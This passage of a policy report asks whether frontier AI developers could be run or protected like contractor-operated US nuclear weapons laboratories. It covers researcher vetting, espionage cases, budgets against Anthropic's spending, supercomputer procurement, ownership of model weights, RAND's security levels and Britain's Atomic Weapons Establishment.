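The Manhattan Project used several of these routes. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year after Italy declared war on the United States. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had left Germany in the 1930s and become an American citizen in 1941. Britain hurriedly naturalised the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch so that he could join its mission to Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, joined the same mission without changing his citizenship.

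A citizens-only rule would have excluded Fermi and Rotblat. It would also have excluded the spy Klaus Fuchs, whom the Army accepted on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, but not the other three known spies at Los Alamos, who were Americans. Fuchs's case is a good argument against relying on allied clearances without further checks.

The wartime refugees are an imperfect comparison for Chinese researchers today. Many of the refugees had fled the governments that the bomb was meant to defeat, and few wanted to go home. A Chinese researcher may have parents in China whom officials can threaten, and a well-paid job waiting there. According to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, Chinese law compels citizens to disclose information useful to the state.

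Excluding Chinese researchers also has a drawback, because China's AI industry now offers those who return the chance to work on frontier models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its later study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, measured where top researchers work. The American share fell from 46.4 percent in 2022 to 34.2 percent in 2025, while China's rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The researcher Matt Sheehan argues in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) that the benefits of hiring Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage. He may be right about AI research as a whole, but espionage is a greater concern with the few people who can copy a model's weights, because one theft could give away the whole model.

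### Vetting without clearances

A company could also vet its staff more thoroughly without putting them through the clearance system. Just Security proposes matching the checks to each person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restriction lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons would face questions about foreign travel, contacts and finances. People who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

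Nationality alone would not disqualify anyone under this scheme. A Chinese employee might still need an export licence for some work and would have to stay away from it until the licence was granted. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep Chinese citizens out of some weapons-related tests completely.

Company vetting has its own legal difficulties. California law requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an employee to tell the employee its scope and let them request a copy of the report, which is awkward when the report concerns possible links to a foreign intelligence service. Federal law also generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over recent permanent residents and refugees, except when a law or government contract requires citizenship. A company acting on its own therefore has less freedom to prefer citizens than one with a classified contract.

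Federal help could solve part of this. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by helping with vetting. Under Just Security's plan, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. An AI researcher who lost a job over a secret recommendation would need a right to a hearing, like the one DOE applicants have.

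AI security specialists want better vetting but rate other measures as more important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work was among the priorities, but not among the ten that participants rated most important. Those ten included two technical protections for model weights: encrypting them while the model runs, and storing them in tamper-resistant hardware. The sample was small, and some of the paper's writers work for companies that sell AI security services. Still, the ranking makes sense, because better hardware would reduce the number of people who could copy the weights, and so fewer people would need clearance.

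### Calling in experts during a crisis

The government may need cleared AI specialists long before anyone builds a cleared AI laboratory. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the law and AI research institute LawAI, examines how quickly agencies could bring in outside experts after an event such as the theft of a model's weights. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months.

Each route has its own limits:

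- The exchange scheme that lets agencies share the cost of borrowed staff excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers.
- Agencies can appoint temporary experts and consultants from companies, but those people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- A more flexible type of appointment, called Schedule A, has no way to share the cost of a specialist's pay with the employer.

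Experts with company shares may also have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect their employer. Few people would sell valuable shares for a job lasting a few weeks.

The contractor model avoids most of the hiring problems because the operator does the hiring, but the clearance problems remain. LawAI found that a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence sources can take from six months to more than a year. Past drug use may also disqualify some specialists or deter them from applying, particularly in Silicon Valley. LawAI recommends issuing more temporary clearances and asking about drug use over a shorter period. The second change would require few resources and would also help a cleared AI laboratory.

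LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI specialists who would get clearances in advance, train together and take leave from their jobs in an emergency. LawAI suggests DOE as one possible host. DOE would first have to either relax its rule against clearing people just to build a pool or give the reservists regular classified work.

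## Could a laboratory contract fund and build a frontier model?

Even if a cleared AI laboratory found enough citizens to staff it, it would still have to pay for computers, which cost a developer far more than its employees do. Anthropic's employee costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $1.7 billion, about a tenth of its operating expenses. The government would need to fund the computers every year and buy them fast enough to keep up with the companies.

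### Anthropic's spending and NNSA's budget

Congress gave NNSA $25.4 billion for fiscal 2026, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, plus $3.9 billion in one-time money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.5 billion in the third. Anthropic therefore spent more in those six months than NNSA's regular budget for the year.

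The available figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's regular budget, fiscal 2026 | $25.4 billion | Weapons, nonproliferation, naval reactors and federal salaries |
| NNSA's obligations to its operators, fiscal 2023 | Over $18 billion | Money legally committed to M&O contracts that year |
| Los Alamos's funding, fiscal 2026 | $5.4 billion | The whole site, including cleanup by another contractor |
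| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | Three months of sales, before any costs |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, same quarter | $17.5 billion | Includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations |
| Anthropic's commitments | $895.4 billion | Future purchases and leases, mostly for computing |

The Los Alamos figure comes from *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), a tally of DOE's numbers by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. It is more than twice the yearly average NNSA expected when Triad won the contract in 2018. The group says NNSA and other agencies want to raise it to $7 billion in fiscal 2027, with 86 percent going to nuclear weapons.

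Anthropic's commitments are about 35 times NNSA's 2026 budget, but the company will pay them over many years. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If sales fell badly, Anthropic might have to renegotiate some of these deals.

None of these figures gives the cost of building a frontier model. Many of Anthropic's computers are used to serve customers, and a laboratory that worked only for the government would have far fewer users. The table below shows what such a laboratory would cost at different shares of Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate of about $70 billion a year.

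| Share of Anthropic's spending | Cost per year | Share of NNSA's 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 billion | 28% |
| 25% | $17.5 billion | 69% |
| 50% | $35 billion | 138% |

The right share is hard to guess, because developers do not publish how they divide their computing between research and customers. At 10 percent, the AI laboratory would cost about as much as Los Alamos would under the 2027 request, an amount Congress could plausibly pay. At 50 percent, it would cost more than the whole nuclear weapons complex.

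### Appropriations and investors

NNSA has to ask Congress for money every year, and officials begin drafting the request about 18 months before the fiscal year starts. For fiscal 2027 it requested $32.8 billion, an increase of 29 percent. The House Armed Services Committee put $32.8 billion in its version of the yearly defence bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. That bill only authorises spending, and a separate appropriations act has to provide the money. Members also questioned the size of the increase and the cost of NNSA's projects.

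NNSA plans for its budget to grow about 2 percent a year after 2027, reaching $35.5 billion in fiscal 2031. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If a budget officer had started planning an AI laboratory in early 2025, their figures would have been badly out of date by the time the money arrived.

Companies can raise money much faster. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It also hoped to raise around $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

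A federal agency could not have signed most of Anthropic's contracts. Federal law generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so long contracts usually make later payments depend on later budgets. For example, Los Alamos's announcement of its next two supercomputers described the funding as "contingent upon the availability of appropriations". A company building a data centre for one customer would want a firmer commitment or a higher price.

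Private money has its own risks. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because computing on short contracts costs significantly more than computing on long ones. The Straits Times described investors as increasingly nervous about the sums going into AI. Congress has paid for warheads for 80 years without relying on sales, so a government laboratory might be the only large AI project still hiring if investors lost confidence.

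### What would happen to the company's sales?

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, federal cost rules require the operator to credit the government with income related to costs the government has reimbursed. If Anthropic operated a government laboratory and kept all its customers, the government would therefore pay $17.5 billion a quarter and get about $17 billion back. The net cost of around $600 million a quarter, plus the fee, looks like a bargain.

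The bargain depends on the customers staying. If half of them left and costs did not change, the government would owe another $8.5 billion a quarter, or $34 billion a year, which is more than NNSA's 2026 budget. Some costs would fall, since serving fewer customers takes fewer computers, but payments on long leases would continue.

Secrecy would drive some customers away. The company could still sell older, unclassified models, but customers would compare them with its competitors' latest releases. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that customers have alternatives.

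Investors would have even less reason to stay. At the rate Triad earned in fiscal 2021, the fee on Anthropic's yearly spending would be about $1.5 billion, or 0.1 percent of a $1.5 trillion valuation. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15 percent in the third quarter. Investors who bought shares at that valuation would not accept the fee in place of commercial profits, so the government would have to buy them out or leave the commercial business alone.

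If a subsidiary instead ran a separate government laboratory, Congress would have to pay the whole cost because the company's sales would not fund it.

### Buying a supercomputer at Los Alamos

In October 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two new supercomputers, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building both around Nvidia's newest chips. They are part of a $370 million DOE investment, according to TipRanks' *HP Enterprise to build Mission and Vision supercomputers with Nvidia*.

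Planning for Mission had started more than two years earlier. Los Alamos posted a draft specification in September 2023, and Mission's timetable has slipped since. The original dates below come from the laboratory's first schedule, and the later ones come mostly from its June 2026 newsletter, *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission*.

| Step | First plan | Later date |
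|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Choice of builder | July 2024, with a contract in May 2025 | Announced October 2025 |
| Main delivery | Late 2026 or early 2027 | September 2027 |
| Ready for use | Acceptance in August or September 2027 | Classified work from March 2028 |

Mission will take about four and a half years from draft specification to classified work. A small part of it, a two-rack system called Starlight that will run finished AI models, was due in November 2026. The main delivery includes a section for training models with more than 500 billion parameters, or weights. Vision has slipped too. Los Alamos first expected it to be running in 2027, and NNSA (2026) now gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment of the two machines.

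Mission's predecessor, Crossroads, followed a similar path. Los Alamos asked in January 2019 for bids to deliver it in 2021, according to insideHPC's *LANL Solicits Bids for 18 MW Crossroads Supercomputer for Delivery in 2021* (2019). The first parts were scheduled to arrive in spring 2022, and the laboratory planned to begin production work on it that autumn. The contract was worth $105 million, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020).

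Colossus, a commercial data centre in Memphis, went up much faster. Elon Musk's xAI said in 2024 that it had built the first phase, with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. SpaceX now owns Colossus and rents capacity there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an article on an investment site. One month's rent is more than three times the DOE investment that includes both Mission and Vision. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, which is shorter than the delay to Los Alamos's call for bids.

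The comparison is somewhat unfair to Los Alamos. Colossus began in a disused factory, and building a data centre on an empty site would take longer. Los Alamos had also chosen chips that were not yet on sale and expected the first server with the new processor only in summer 2026, so part of the wait was for Nvidia's chips. It wanted a machine suited to weapons simulations, which the commercial market does not provide.

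Even if everything at Los Alamos ran on time, Mission would be a research-scale machine by the standards of a frontier AI developer. DOE sought a 20-megawatt machine, according to TechRadar's *Nothing personal*, while Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, or 250 times as much power. A separate deal with Google and Broadcom should supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027 to 2031.

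### Late buildings and faster approvals

A cleared AI laboratory would also need buildings, power lines and cooling, and NNSA's record on construction is poor. Cost overruns on its major projects under construction rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delays grew from 9 years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). Two buildings for processing uranium at Y-12 account for about 80 percent of the extra cost. Seven of the other 14 projects had gone, or were expected to go, more than 20 percent over budget.

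GAO often attributed the overruns to poor project management by the operators, as well as to rising prices and poor work by suppliers. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that every NNSA construction project had been over budget and late. That is probably a little overstated, since GAO's figures are consistent with some projects having stayed close to their budgets.

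These projects are a weak guide to how NNSA would handle a data centre, because a uranium plant is a one-off design that must not leak or start a chain reaction, whereas a data centre is a fairly standard building. GAO also left out some computer purchases, which DOE manages under different rules. The building would still fall under the normal rules, which require Congress to approve specific funds for any construction project costing more than $34 million. That would include almost any AI data centre.

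DOE has been trying to speed up its projects. In March 2025 the energy secretary told officials to let laboratories approve more of their own projects and to hold fewer independent reviews. By January 2026 DOE and NNSA had 80 projects above $50 million at contractor-run sites, together worth up to $65.5 billion, according to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*. Eight laboratory projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion were planned to take from about five to almost twelve years.

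GAO said it was too early to tell whether the changes saved time or money. It also warned that cutting reviews could hide problems until they became expensive. Frequent reviews by outside experts had helped DOE's Office of Science improve its record, and GAO took that office off its high-risk list in 2009.

NNSA was more cautious than the Office of Science. Its lawyers advised that only federal officials could approve a project's main stages, so it did not plan to give operators that power. A few weeks after GAO reported, DOE issued a new order, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), which lets officials give operators authority over projects below $300 million. They can also do this for larger projects, including "standard commercial construction", if the risk is fairly low and the operator has a good record. A data centre might qualify, but a newly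 formed operator would have no record. The order lets NNSA keep its own policies, so the weapons laboratories may see less change.

NNSA is avoiding some of these procedures by expanding its Kansas City plant through lease-to-own agreements with a developer instead of as an ordinary construction project. The expansion will cost an estimated $6.4 billion over 20 years. A cleared AI laboratory could lease a data centre in the same way and fit it out for classified work, but it would still depend on Congress for the rent.

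### Who would own the model?

Ownership would depend on who paid for each asset and when. The table applies DOE's usual contract terms to an AI company that became a laboratory operator. Nobody has tested these terms on a frontier model, so the answers are probable at best.

| Asset | Likely owner | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the company trained before the contract | The company | The government would need a licence to use them |
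| Weights trained with contract money | The government | The company could not take them when it left |
| Company model retrained on government data | Disputed | Nobody can separate the two contributions |
| Training code written under the contract | The government has unlimited rights | The company might get permission to claim copyright |
| Patentable inventions | Usually the company | The government gets a free licence |

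Retraining would cause the most trouble. If a developer brought its best model to Los Alamos and trained it further on results from nuclear tests, the new weights would contain the company's investment and Restricted Data. The company could not take the weights back, and the government could not hand them to a new operator without the company's agreement. DOE could avoid the problem by buying the original model outright, but the developer might set a very high price.

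The right to own patents would do little to protect an AI company. Developers usually keep their training methods secret rather than patent them, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly. When the government has unlimited rights in technical data, it can generally share that data with other contractors, including the company's competitors. Classification would limit who could see the data, but a competitor with cleared staff could qualify.

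The operator would also have little money to gain. For running a laboratory that costs $7 billion a year, it might earn a fee of about $150 million, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Battelle and Honeywell are in the business of running laboratories, but an AI developer would have to take researchers, its scarcest resource, away from its own products. It would also have to either cover the part of their pay that the government does not reimburse or stop paying it.

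A company might still agree for other reasons. AT&T ran Sandia for decades without a fee because the president asked it to. An AI developer might want access to classified data, federal help against spies, or influence over the rules its competitors would have to follow. It might also fear that the government would impose something worse. But a company that agreed for political reasons might leave if the politics changed, and the laboratory would depend on it for its most important skills.

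### The case for the government

The laboratories are very good at buying and running large computers. Livermore's El Capitan was the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2025, at 1.742 exaflops, or about 1.7 billion billion calculations a second, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE and National Nuclear Security Administration details upcoming ATS-5 supercomputer*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that Nvidia counts seven DOE supercomputers among its contracts and that its competitor AMD has announced two more.

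El Capitan's rank overstates its value for AI. The ranking tests very precise arithmetic, which weapons simulations need but AI training mostly does not. Companies also rarely enter their AI clusters. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, fewer than half as many chips as the first phase of Colossus. The laboratories have the engineers to run a large AI cluster securely, but they have not had the money to buy one.

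Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who moved from government computing to the AI industry, thinks the government should not try to build its own version of that industry. His *A critique of the call for public AI*, a response to a 2024 proposal for publicly owned AI, argues that the government could not hire enough experts, though he does not blame the contractor model for this. He cites the contractors that run Oak Ridge and Los Alamos as proof that the government can get advanced computing by working with suppliers, without owning every step from the chip to the application.

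Mission fits Lockwood's argument well. Los Alamos says it concentrates its own money on the features weapons codes need and relies on the huge commercial investment in AI for the rest. But Lockwood also doubted that a big technology company would ever withhold a product from the government over a policy disagreement. Anthropic did something close to that in 2026, when it refused to drop its limits on military use. If the government cannot rely on companies to supply models on terms it accepts, it has a stronger reason to pay for its own.

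The federal government could afford a frontier model if it thought the need was great enough. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and took roughly 0.4 percent of US economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be around $125 billion, nearly five times NNSA's 2026 budget and well above what Anthropic was spending in late 2026. Total military spending in the Second World War took a share of the economy about a hundred times larger than the Manhattan Project's.

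Congress approved such sums during a war, and General Groves had no private companies competing with him to build a bomb. A government laboratory today would bid for the same chips, electricity and researchers as several developers, each spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Its funding would also have to keep growing, because a frontier model is out of date within months. A single emergency appropriation would therefore not be enough, whereas the Manhattan Project could stop expanding once it had a working bomb.

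A contract laboratory with $7 billion a year could probably build a useful model for the government's own work, especially if it started from a company's weights and leased its data centre. It would be unlikely to keep pace with the leading companies on that budget. Taking over a whole developer through such a contract looks much less practical, because the government would have to pay the company's enormous bills while making its sales harder to sustain.

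## What other arrangements could protect a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer could adopt some of the weapons laboratories' security methods without becoming a weapons laboratory itself. How many it needs depends on who it expects will try to steal its models. Stopping a criminal gang with stolen passwords takes much less security than stopping a foreign intelligence service willing to spend years placing an agent.

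### How much protection is enough?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 security and AI specialists. Each level describes the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. The top three call for several independent layers of defence, so a thief who gets past one still has to get past the others.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
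|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

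Sella Nevo, who led the study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not reach that level by themselves, for two reasons. A company suffers only part of the harm when a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. Both reasons are convincing, though a company that expected to lose its whole lead to a thief would have a strong incentive to spend more.

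The outlook for protecting trained models has improved since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 data centers that would only run trained models, and says engineers could build them now with proven technology. The designs include data diodes, which let information pass in one direction only. Users would have to accept fixed software and very limited connections, so RAND recommends the data centers for national security, emergencies and trials.

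Training is harder to protect because researchers keep changing the code. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for a whole development network with no outside connections. It was written for a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The rules are meant to protect against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the result.

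Disconnected models cannot serve paying customers, but Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once AI systems do most AI research, because a company's best model may then be worth more used internally than sold. That could be true of an unreleased model, but the company would still need products to pay for its computers. Nevo told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to put a model online while ensuring that nobody could extract its weights.

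### The ordinary defence contractor

Boeing and Lockheed Martin do classified work in their own buildings with their own staff, under rules in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. To enter this system, a company needs a federal agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified information. Its senior managers need clearances, and it must appoint a security officer and run a programme to detect insider threats. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees most of these companies and inspects roughly 12,500 cleared sites.

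DCSA also examines foreign ownership, and can require measures such as keeping a foreign shareholder's representatives away from classified work. This would matter to AI developers, several of which have taken money from Gulf or Asian investors. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance suggests that foreign investment does not rule out a clearance.

The government pays for the personnel investigations, while the company pays for its safes, guards and secure rooms and recovers some of that cost through the prices it charges the government. A company like Lockheed Martin sells mostly to governments, so the expense is a normal part of its business. An AI developer with millions of commercial customers would have to absorb much of the expense or pass it on to those customers.

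The larger problem is that these rules protect only the government's secrets. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A company could hold a Top Secret clearance for its Pentagon work and still leave the weights of its best commercial model under ordinary company security. To classify the weights, the government would first need some control over them, probably through a contract.

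Dongfan "Greg" Chung, a Boeing engineer who had held a Secret clearance, collected company documents for China over many years. In 2006 the FBI found more than 250,000 pages at his home. The charges concerned Boeing's trade secrets on the Space Shuttle and a rocket, and a judge sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison. The government had looked into his past for the clearance, but that did not stop him from taking company secrets that were not classified.

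### A small classified unit

A developer could instead put only its most sensitive work under government rules, which would not apply to the rest of its staff. The company would own the site, employ the staff and pay for its own research, and the government would pay for whatever it ordered.

Nevo thinks SL5 rules would bind only a small group, the people with direct access to the full weights of a company's best model. He told AI Frontiers that most work in AI companies doesn't need that access. Some of RAND's specialists thought the weights could not be safe unless at most a few dozen people had access, but others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

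The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests a larger group. It would put model development, training and internal use on the disconnected network, which staff could reach only from hardened rooms. Only people in the top vetting category could enter those rooms without an escort, and even they could not enter alone. Researchers who worked there every day would need either that vetting or a constant escort. The inner zone holding the weights could still be small, but the protected area around it would include much of the research staff.

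Part of the disagreement is over whether to protect only model weights or research ideas too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five security levels for research ideas. Some of the measures would affect remote work, travel and communication, and some might take government support and years of preparation. The paper leaves companies to decide which ideas justify such measures. A unit that protected training methods as well as weights would have to be larger.

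Small units can fail too. In the 1970s TRW, which made car parts and spy satellites, employed Christopher Boyce, a clerk in his early twenties, in a vault that handled CIA communications. He photographed documents, and a friend sold them to the Soviet Union. Boyce later told senators that staff drank alcohol in the vault. Because few people could enter, there was hardly anyone to notice such misconduct.

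### Accredited buildings and federal land

Cloud companies are already moving AI computers into secure buildings. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave will run its cloud for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), sealed rooms where agencies handle classified intelligence. Leidos, a defence contractor, will obtain the accreditation and manage the cyber defences. CoreWeave provides the computers and gains a federal business without having to learn the accreditation system itself.

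A developer could protect its own weights by keeping them in a SCIF-type building. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's building standard for that purpose, with windowless shielded rooms, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time and no wireless devices. The company's security chief, rather than a government accreditor, would approve the building, which is faster but leaves the company to assess its own compliance.

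Hardware could also limit how fast data can leave the rooms holding the weights. If a model were two terabytes and the link carried one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. The limit would be awkward for a developer that trains one model across several sites, because staff would have to carry encrypted drives between the sites.

Building on federal land would give a developer only limited protection. In July 2025 DOE picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, as places where companies could build AI data centres. The main attractions were available land, power and quicker permits. A company there could own the building, employ the staff and run an ordinary commercial service. The government would be its landlord, but the company would have to arrange any clearances or classified network separately.

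Nevo would go further and have the government own the buildings. His plan starts with small pilot sites for running models, which could also securely hold a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and private partners would operate them much as contractors operate DOE's laboratories. Researchers could remain the developer's employees and keep their shares, and the pay cap would affect them only if the government reimbursed their salaries. This is probably the most useful way to copy part of the laboratory model, because the government would fund the secure buildings and the company would still compete for talent. Congress would have to provide the money, and the contract would have to specify who could use the models inside.

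### Rules and resident evaluators

The government could also leave ownership and employment as they are and impose security standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven existing regimes, in sectors including nuclear, chemicals and health care, and outlines four options for AI.

| Option | How it would work | Level of security | Burden on industry |
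|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department inspects developers and can suspend their operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers meet standards in order to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and audits its members | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Agencies share intelligence, hacking tests and access to vetting | Low | Low |

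The ratings are the judgement of Mitch and colleagues, and nobody has tried any of these options at full strength on frontier AI. They think only the first option could set requirements strict enough to protect against state attackers, since developers could decline to take part in the others.

Nuclear power is a fairly close precedent for binding standards. Private companies own most American reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets security rules, requires FBI checks on workers and stages mock attacks. Unlike a DOE clearance, permission to enter a plant unescorted is open to foreign citizens. The NRC also stations inspectors at every plant, but they did not prevent guards from sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 2007. The NRC received a tip about the guards and passed it to the plant's owner, which found nothing. The public learned of the problem when a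 guard's video appeared on television.

Congress is considering something similar for AI. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model. The bill, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states pass stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is a discussion draft, and most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage.

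Evaluators of this kind would look mainly for dangerous behaviour in models, not for spies. They might notice lax security, as an NRC inspector would, but they would also be extra people close to unreleased models. The government could reduce that risk by choosing evaluators with clearances and letting them query models without copying them. Two competing bills would have independent organisations do the testing instead. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so vetting outsiders is already a practical problem.

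### Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain has tried both government and contractor management of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds its nuclear warheads. The state ran it directly until 1993, when ministers brought in a private consortium. They hoped, among other things, to avoid civil-service limits on recruitment and to build the facilities for the Trident warhead faster. A second consortium took over in 2000. By 2020 its owners were Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs, and its contract ran to 2025.

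In November 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that he would end the contract early. The Ministry of Defence said that direct ownership would simplify its relationship with AWE, make management of the nuclear deterrent more agile and give better value for money. It did not cite a security failure. Cost and delays probably influenced the decision. Late buildings had helped to bring the contractors in, but in January 2020 the National Audit Office reported that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield was about six years late and more than £1 billion over its original budget. The government was carrying the financial risk.

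The change was quick. AWE's staff worked for a company, AWE plc, whose shares the consortium held only for the length of its contract. The ministry took over the shares on 1 July 2021, eight months after the announcement. AWE plc became a public body with its own board, but it kept its employees and still bought specialist help from private firms. The British government could do this easily because it already owned the sites and the warheads. It would not have this advantage with a private AI company.

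AWE has grown since then, from around 6,000 employees to more than 9,000. In 2025 the government promised £15 billion for warheads over the current parliament. Most of the growth comes from the decision to build a new warhead, which ministers announced in 2020, before the change of ownership. Public ownership evidently did not stop AWE from recruiting, but AWE does not have to compete with companies offering shares worth millions, and its highest salaries normally need Treasury approval.

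The British case provides little evidence about which system keeps secrets better. No theft of warhead designs from AWE is publicly known, either under the consortia or since, but Britain publishes far less about such things than the United States does. One of the better-known lapses of the contractor period involved public employees. In 2013 the Ministry of Defence investigated members of its own police force at Burghfield over claims that they had skipped patrols or slept on duty. Federal agencies in the United States have had far more serious failures, including spies among their own staff.

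A government-run AI body in the United States would not have to use the civil-service pay scale. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, has paid its chief executive about $10 million a year. It can do so partly because its income comes from customers' bills. An AI body funded by taxpayers would face the same political objections to high pay that a laboratory would.

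### What a company could borrow

The arrangements differ most in who owns the site and how much of the work is classified. In the table, "developer" means the AI company.

| Arrangement | Site owner | Employer | Who pays | Classified work | Known security record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOCO weapons laboratory | Government | Operator | Government | Much of it | Proven thefts and repeated losses, widely published |
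| Cleared defence contractor | Company | Company | Mostly government | Government contracts only | Thefts of both classified material and trade secrets |
| Classified unit in a developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus government orders | A small part | Little evidence for AI; a serious leak at TRW |
| Data centre in an accredited building | Private firm or government | Developer or cloud company | Customers | Depends on the customer | Too new to judge |
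| Regulated developer with resident evaluators | Developer | Developer | Developer | Possibly none | Untested for AI |
| Government-run body | Government | Government, or a company it owns | Government | As much as it chooses | Serious spies at US agencies; little published on AWE |

Some of the laboratories' security methods do not depend on government ownership. A company can decide for itself to disconnect a network or restrict access to a folder. Vetting is harder for a company to copy, because only the government can search intelligence files or grant a clearance. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-tier private vetting scheme the strongest a company could feasibly run, but are unsure it would be good enough for SL5 without government involvement.

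Counter-intelligence has to come from the government, but a developer can receive it without giving up its weights. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national policy of deterring AI theft as their top priority and sharing threat information second. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to warn companies about specific plots and to test the companies' security every quarter by attacking their systems with methods that commercial testers cannot legally or practically copy. Some companies might hesitate to let the NSA break into their networks, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agreement limiting what the testers could keep would help.

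| Feature | At a weapons laboratory | Can a company borrow it alone? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal vetting | DOE decides who holds a Q clearance | Partly, through a classified contract or a new law | Non-citizens cannot hold clearances |
| Separate networks | Classified computers have no internet connection | Yes | Models on sale to the public stay exposed |
| Need-to-know | Managers and special approvals limit access | Yes | Researchers can take ideas to a competitor |
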